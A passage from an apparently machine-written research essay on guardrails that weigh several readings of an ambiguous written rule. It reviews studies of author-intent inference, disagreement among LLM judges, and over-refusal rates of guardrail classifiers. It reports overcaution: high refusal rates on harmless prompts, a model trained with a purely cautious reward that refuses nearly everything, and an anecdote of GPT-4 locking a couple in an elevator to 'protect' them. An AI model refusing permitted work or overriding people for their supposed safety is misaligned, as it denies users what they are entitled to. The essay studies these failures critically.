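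Word choice also shows how broadly an instruction is meant to apply. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. She could have called it "the expensive flight", so her words suggest that she cares about the airline but leave open whether she likes paying more. Lin and colleagues model a speaker who wants both to get the right flight now and to convey her general preferences. This gave a 12% relative improvement in accuracy over models that assume she is only identifying a flight. Similarly, a bank that writes "serious financial harm" the day after a fraud may mostly be referring to that fraud.

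### Language models that guess at intentions

Several systems from 2026 still treat the author's intention as a hidden variable but don't explicitly model how the author chooses words. For the request "take care of this email", *GIST-CMTF* (2026) lists possible goals, such as summarising, drafting, sending or archiving, each with a confidence score. It can treat the request as ambiguous if the top score is low, if several scores are close, or if the action would be visible to outsiders. The last condition resembles a guardrail because it requires more certainty when more is at stake. But a confidence score doesn't show which assumptions about the author went into it. If designers learn that she writes carelessly, they can recalculate the weights in the table but have no obvious way to correct the scores.

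*BALAR* (2026) is closer to the Bayesian version. It splits a request into several dimensions of ambiguity, keeps a probability distribution over the user's intention, and asks clarifying questions until it has enough information to answer. These are the follow-up questions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted, and the method doesn't require training the language model further.

How well language models infer intentions is less clear. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) showed models a person's plan and some of her goals, then asked them to name all of her goals. Their success varied. An answer counted as correct only if it included every goal and added none. This strict standard is right for a guardrail, because missing a goal can lead to harm and adding one can lead to a needless refusal. The intention may also change. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the user's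 hidden intention shifts from turn to turn, and the model sees only her words and the conversation so far. A bank's idea of serious harm could also shift after a scandal, without anyone rewriting the instruction.

### When the model of the author is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a wrong model of the author produces wrong weights without warning. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of an irrational person did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In simulations in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), a robot that confused a person who was still learning with one who wasn't barely raised the probability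 of the true reward above 4%.

One such error is being wrong about which options the author was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes to pay more. The bank's guardrail makes the same mistake if it assumes that the designers considered "do not lock up customers' money" and rejected it.

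Freedman and colleagues simulated several versions of the error and measured how much reward the robot lost. The loss was worst when the person had missed the best option and had considered options that the robot didn't know about. Her choice could then be the worst on the robot's list, leading it to infer the opposite of what she wanted. The average loss was 2.06, against 0.23 when the robot's list included everything she had considered. A few very large losses account for most of that average, and the median loss was zero. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options and checking it with the person. For the bank, a long list would avoid the worst case, but the guardrail would still read too much into a phrase that the designers never thought of.

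*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) questions the assumption that authors try to be informative. It compares a literal robot, which expects people simply to pursue their goals, with a pedagogic robot, which expects people to be teaching it. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone who isn't teaching, and someone who does teach can only improve on that result. The literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as the pedagogic robot with a non-teacher. If designers don't know which kind of person their robot will meet, assuming that the person isn't teaching is the safer mistake.

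Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the recorded moves of 60 people in a grid where some tile colours cost points. Some people played only for their own points, while others were told that another person would learn from their moves. The plain robot inferred which colours were safe at least as accurately as the other robot, even when people were trying to teach. They also found that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about their goals. Testing how well a guardrail predicts what designers will write is therefore not enough to validate its weights.

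One reply is to improve the model of the person. The 2022 sensitivity paper also proves that, under certain assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in that model. In its experiments, better models of people consistently led to better inferences. The other reply is to infer the author's habits together with her meaning. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked 99 people to advise tourists on picking mushrooms, either for the patch in front of them or for later patches as well. A listener model that had to infer how far ahead each adviser was thinking scored 0.94 on the rewards it earned in future patches. A listener given that information scored 0.93, and listeners that assumed it was the same for every adviser scored 0.83 and 0.91. All of them beat a literal listener, which scored 0.79,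 and this seems to contradict Milli and Dragan. But the advisers chose their advice from menus, so the listeners had an exact list of what each adviser could have said.

The bank's guardrail could hedge in the same way by assigning some probability to the designers having overlooked locked accounts. If this probability is 5%, the chance that designers who want to protect access write "serious financial harm" rises from 2% to 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.28 = 3.3%. The access reading then has a weight of 0.08, the average probability of harm is 0.053, and the guardrail blocks the transfer. If the probability of an oversight is 1%, the average is 0.039 and the transfer goes ahead. The decision changes at an oversight probability of about 4%, so whoever sets it has to know the designers well enough to distinguish 1% from 5%.

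## Language models that apply a written rule: disagreement and refusals

A guardrail could also get its weights by giving the rule to several language models and counting how many adopt each reading. Companies already use language models to judge content against written policies, so researchers can measure how often the models disagree about a rule and how much harmless content they block. Almost none of this research uses a posterior over readings, but it provides measured numbers, whereas those in the bank example were invented.

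### Five models and 56 rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, treat language models as a panel of judges. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and rephrased each as a rule, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then decided whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied.

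For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about universal equality and one about humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%. These shares can be much higher than each model's own rate of dissent, because one dissenter is enough to break the consensus. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, the panel would split on half of the conversations. A share of 85% would require each model to do so about a third of the time.

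Some of the disagreement may come from rules that don't fit the conversation, more than from what their words mean. Most chatbot conversations don't concern torture, so if a rule says that every reply must "discourage and oppose" it, it is unclear whether a soup recipe complies. The usual methods for training models on such rules never check whether a rule applies to a situation, as He and colleagues point out.

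They also told the models to read each rule either narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose, and selected the conversations where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts. Without any instruction, all five models' verdicts tended to match the broad reading, though most models tended toward the narrow reading on a few rules. A broad reading of a prohibition usually forbids more, so a guardrail built on one of these models may be strict before anyone adds a second reading. In an informal test, GPT-4 played an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not allow a human to come to harm, and it locked a couple in the elevator to protect them from a virus outside.

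### Three evaluators and one long specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used stronger models and a much longer text. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received all of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and judged 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models to requests designed to force a choice between two values. Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.42.

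These rates imply that the three evaluators disagreed on about 42% of the responses and that at least one evaluator flagged between 58% and 66% of them. A guardrail that blocked everything any evaluator flagged would therefore be considerably stricter than Sonnet alone.

This happens because no evaluator was the strictest on every topic. When a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods, while Sonnet flagged it because leaving out established theories sacrificed accuracy. When a user asked how banks assess loans, Sonnet passed the answer and o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the text rather than to oversights. The evaluators' objections to different things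 add up, as the twenty mistaken readings do in the bank example.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the verdicts. They took the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most and counted how often all five models' answers failed. This happened for 9.7% of requests when a majority of evaluators decided, and for 49.4% when a single objection was enough. If a guardrail had to choose among the five answers, the stricter rule would leave the user without an answer about half the time. The requests were unusually hard, though, and no one determined which objections were right. The comparison therefore shows how much the stricter rule would increase refusals on these requests, but not how many harms it would prevent.

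### What rewriting the rule does

Rewriting an ambiguous rule can make interpreters agree almost completely. He et al. had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under twelve strategies adapted from legal practice, and counted each strategy as an interpreter. A smaller model proposed new wordings that reduced the disagreement. The table gives the results for five rules on 5,000 new conversations. Disagreement is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly.

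| Original rule, in short | Revised rule, in short | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
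| Minimize long-term risks | Prioritize actions that reduce such risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A soup recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it complies with the new rule regardless of whether it complied with the old one. The revision resolves the dispute in favor of one reading, and He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee the meaning the rule's author intended.

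The same method could rewrite "Do not destroy company records" as "Do not delete any stored copy of a company record". Interpreters would agree much more, but the guardrail would block every deletion of a duplicate, even if the writer intended the manager's meaning. Showing the writer the revision would prevent this, because she could reject it.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues kept the rules' wording and told all five models to interpret them using the same strategy. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, without this instruction. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. A shared strategy also favours one reading over others, but rule writers can choose the strategy, and a sentence such as "read these rules narrowly" may settle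 many cases they never considered.

### Vote shares as weights

Suppose the bank uses nine models to classify whether a customer who can't reach her money has suffered "serious financial harm", and one outputs yes. The access reading, which counts this as serious financial harm, then has a vote share of 0.11. That would be the correct weight if one in nine designers who write the phrase meant the access reading, but the vote doesn't establish this because it only records how models apply the phrase.

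A small panel also tends to miss rare readings. If each model had a 5% chance of adopting the access reading, nine independent models would all miss it 63% of the time. A guardrail that used vote shares as prior weights would then give that reading a prior of zero, which no later evidence could raise.

In practice the models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language puzzles, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each puzzle, and the majority's answer counted as correct. For *k* judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

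k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On the main set of puzzles, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, about 2.6. With two independent votes, the chance of missing a reading that 5% of models would adopt rises to about 90%.

All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 puzzles, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have made almost no unanimous mistakes. If the panel's unanimous reading of a harm description were as reliable, giving no weight to other readings would exclude the correct one about once in eleven times. The error rate could be higher for a bank with its own definition of harm, since Kohli measured the models against what most people think.

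Other studies also suggest that models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly between models that are individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. Replacing a panel's models with more accurate ones could therefore increase the number of misreadings they share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. The paper lists overly literal reading by every judge as one possible cause, but its data can't separate this from shared training or from conventions the scoring guide left unstated.

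More sophisticated ways of counting the votes help little. In Kohli's tests, established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For a harm description, those examples would have to come from its author, like the label on the frozen account. Designers who have them can update the weights on the readings directly, so the panel is more useful for proposing readings than for weighing them.

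### Choosing whose reading counts

Designers can also take the weights from people. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each person in a pool of labelers would judge a new example. The developer then decides how many seats on a jury go to labelers with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly fills those seats at random, predicts each juror's verdict and averages the verdicts within each jury. It outputs the median of those averages.

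This is in effect the averaging rule with seats as weights. On a jury of twelve, each seat has a weight of about 0.083, so with a rejection threshold of 0.05, a single juror who considers locked savings harmful can block the fixed-term account. On a jury of a hundred, it would take six such jurors. The bank could reserve seats for customers who live on their savings, and anyone could see that it had. Jury learning therefore suits deciding whose idea of harm the bank should adopt, but it doesn't show what the people who wrote the instruction meant, unless the jurors happen to know them.

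Later work measures how people apply a written rule. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, had American adults apply 20 versions of a university speech policy to 20 real campus controversies. Each policy had 30 raters, split evenly between Republicans, Independents and Democrats. The raters said whether the policy permitted the conduct and, separately, whether it prohibited it, which also catches policies that barely address a case. Averaging the two answers gives a verdict *x* between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). If x̄ is the mean verdict, the disagreement about a case is

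4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄) = 4 × [average of x(1 − x)] + 4 × [variance of x between raters]

The first term on the right measures how undecided individual raters are, and the second measures how much they differ from each other. If all 30 raters are torn, x is 0.5 for everyone and the disagreement is 1, all from the first term. If half are sure the policy allows the conduct and half are sure it forbids it, the disagreement is again 1, but all from the second term. The first case resembles the half-finished draft that may or may not be a record, and the second resembles the manager and the lawyer. Designers could therefore compare the two terms to check whether their rule has distinct readings for a guardrail to weigh.

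Each participant received $6 for applying two policies to all 20 cases, or about $1,800 for the whole study. Simulated raters would be cheaper, but when Dong and colleagues ranked the policies by ambiguity, the simulated ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the human one. Directly asking a model about each policy's ambiguity worked much worse.

Human moderators also disagree. *The Gray Area* (2026), which examines disputed decisions on Reddit, treats much of this disagreement as inherent rather than accidental. According to *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), written moderation rules often permit several defensible decisions about the same post. Measuring a model by its agreement with moderators therefore mixes the model's errors with differences between moderators and ambiguity in the policy.

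*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When the models disagreed, they also tended to cite different rules. Two of the researchers compared the justifications in these cases and preferred one model's 51% of the time. Human ratings this evenly split can show that both readings are defensible, but they don't support giving one a much larger weight.

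### How much harmless content classifiers block

Most tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, from 2024, includes questions about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench has a larger set of seemingly toxic prompts, and developers often report results on its 1,000 hardest prompts.

*Exstill* (2026) compares several guardrails on those thousand prompts. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, is built to apply whatever written policy its operator supplies, so it is one of the closest existing products to a guardrail with a harm description. It flagged 90.5% of the prompts. The paper's own classifiers flagged far fewer, but the comparison comes from their developer, which competes with the makers of the other guardrails.

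*PGuard* (2026) also measures refusals of ordinary requests and finds them much rarer. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a low refusal rate on XSTest for its guardrail, Arbiter.

| Guardrail | Harmless material | Share blocked | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OR-Bench, thousand hardest | 90.5% | *Exstill* |
| Qwen3Guard, two sizes | OR-Bench, thousand hardest | 72.7% to 82.2% | *Exstill* |
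| Polyglot-DC, two sizes | OR-Bench, thousand hardest | 7.2% and 14.9% | *Exstill* |
| PGuard, most cautious to least | XSTest and OR-Bench, average | 15.35% to 6.12% | *PGuard* |
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.80% | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework* |
| PGuard, all versions | Ordinary text requests | 3.69% to 5.05% | *PGuard* |

The rate of wrongful refusals on ordinary requests matters most for an agent that takes many steps. If a guardrail had an independent 4% chance of wrongly blocking each harmless step, a fifty-step task would run without interruption only 13% of the time.

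*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrails and found that some older ones, LlamaGuard-2 and the ShieldGemma series, blocked safe content much more often than they let unsafe content through.

Some of these refusals come from misunderstanding the request rather than from ambiguity. For example, no sensible reading of "harm" would support a classifier's objection to killing a computer process. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that receive their policy in the prompt, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored higher than both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. Limited ability may therefore explain some of the smaller models' refusals.

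Other "false" refusals may occur because the guardrail applies a stricter policy than the benchmark's creators intended. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) finds that the guardrail WildGuard matches the labels of one test set, Aegis, but is too strict for another from OpenAI. A guardrail's published false-refusal rate therefore depends partly on how the benchmark defines harm, since the same verdict can count as correct on one benchmark and as over-refusal on another.

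### Blocking when either classifier objects

The Qwen Team came close to testing a rule that blocks content forbidden under any reading. To prepare training data for Qwen3Guard, they trained strict and lenient classifiers by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. They labeled examples "controversial" where the two kinds of classifier disagreed. The finished guardrail can treat controversial content as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode, so strict mode roughly corresponds to blocking content that either kind of classifier labels unsafe.

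The report gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed harms and false alarms. For the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, some of the scores on user requests were:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

Across the seven English test sets of this kind, strict mode has an average F1 of 86.2 and loose mode 86.3. The Qwen Team's headline figure of 90.0 is nearly four points higher because it uses the better mode for each test set. Choosing that mode requires knowing how strict each set's authors meant to be. Always using strict mode did not improve the average, but F1 weights missed harms and false alarms much more equally than a designer worried about catastrophes would.

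The two classifiers also represent two levels of strictness rather than two meanings of a sentence. If the strict one flags nearly everything that the lenient one flags, combining them adds few refusals to those the strict one already makes. Combining readings that forbid different things would add more refusals.

The Qwen Team's report also describes a small model trained with a purely cautious reward, which counted anything unsafe or controversial as a failure and ignored helpfulness. The model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of these refusals were appropriate, because 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful. But if the rate covers the whole test set, the model must also have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts. As in the exploding bandit, caution made the system less useful when nothing penalised refusing. A second reward that penalised refusals and counted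 helpfulness brought the refusal rate down to 5.3%, while WildGuard rated 98.1% of the responses safe, compared with 64.7% before training.

### An experiment with the authors' own verdicts

No published study appears to have tested blocking content whenever at least one of several readings of the same rule forbids it, with missed harms and false refusals counted against what the rule's author meant. Existing benchmarks can't easily be used for this test. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which tests how models apply moderation rules to images and text, removes cases in which the policy's ambiguity can't be resolved, and those are the cases on which the readings would disagree.

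An experiment could extend the earlier proposal for testing semantic coverage, in which people who write instructions judge fully described outcomes. Each writer would draft one rule for an AI agent and then judge about a hundred outcomes before seeing anyone else's interpretation. To find difficult cases, the researchers could use the method of Dong and colleagues, who asked a model for situations that comply with one version of a policy but violate another.

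The authors would judge some cases again a week later to check how stable their verdicts are. They would also mark situations they had never considered, so the researchers could analyse those verdicts separately. The sample would have to be large, because if authors mean the unusual reading in 5% of rules, 400 rules would contain only about 20 useful examples.

A language model would then propose readings of each rule. The researchers could compare weights from a panel's votes, a human jury, a model of the author and a few labelled cases. For each set of weights, they would apply the averaging rule, the worst-case rule at several cutoffs and the check for at least one violated reading.

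The most important comparison is with a guardrail that uses only the most likely reading but has a lower rejection threshold. Any guardrail can catch more harm by refusing more, so the researchers should compare the two guardrails at the same rate of false refusals. If the one that considers several readings still misses fewer harms, it protects against ambiguity in a way that a lower threshold does not. The researchers should also separate harms missed because no model proposed the right reading from harms missed because the cutoff removed it, since lowering α can help only when the cutoff is the cause.
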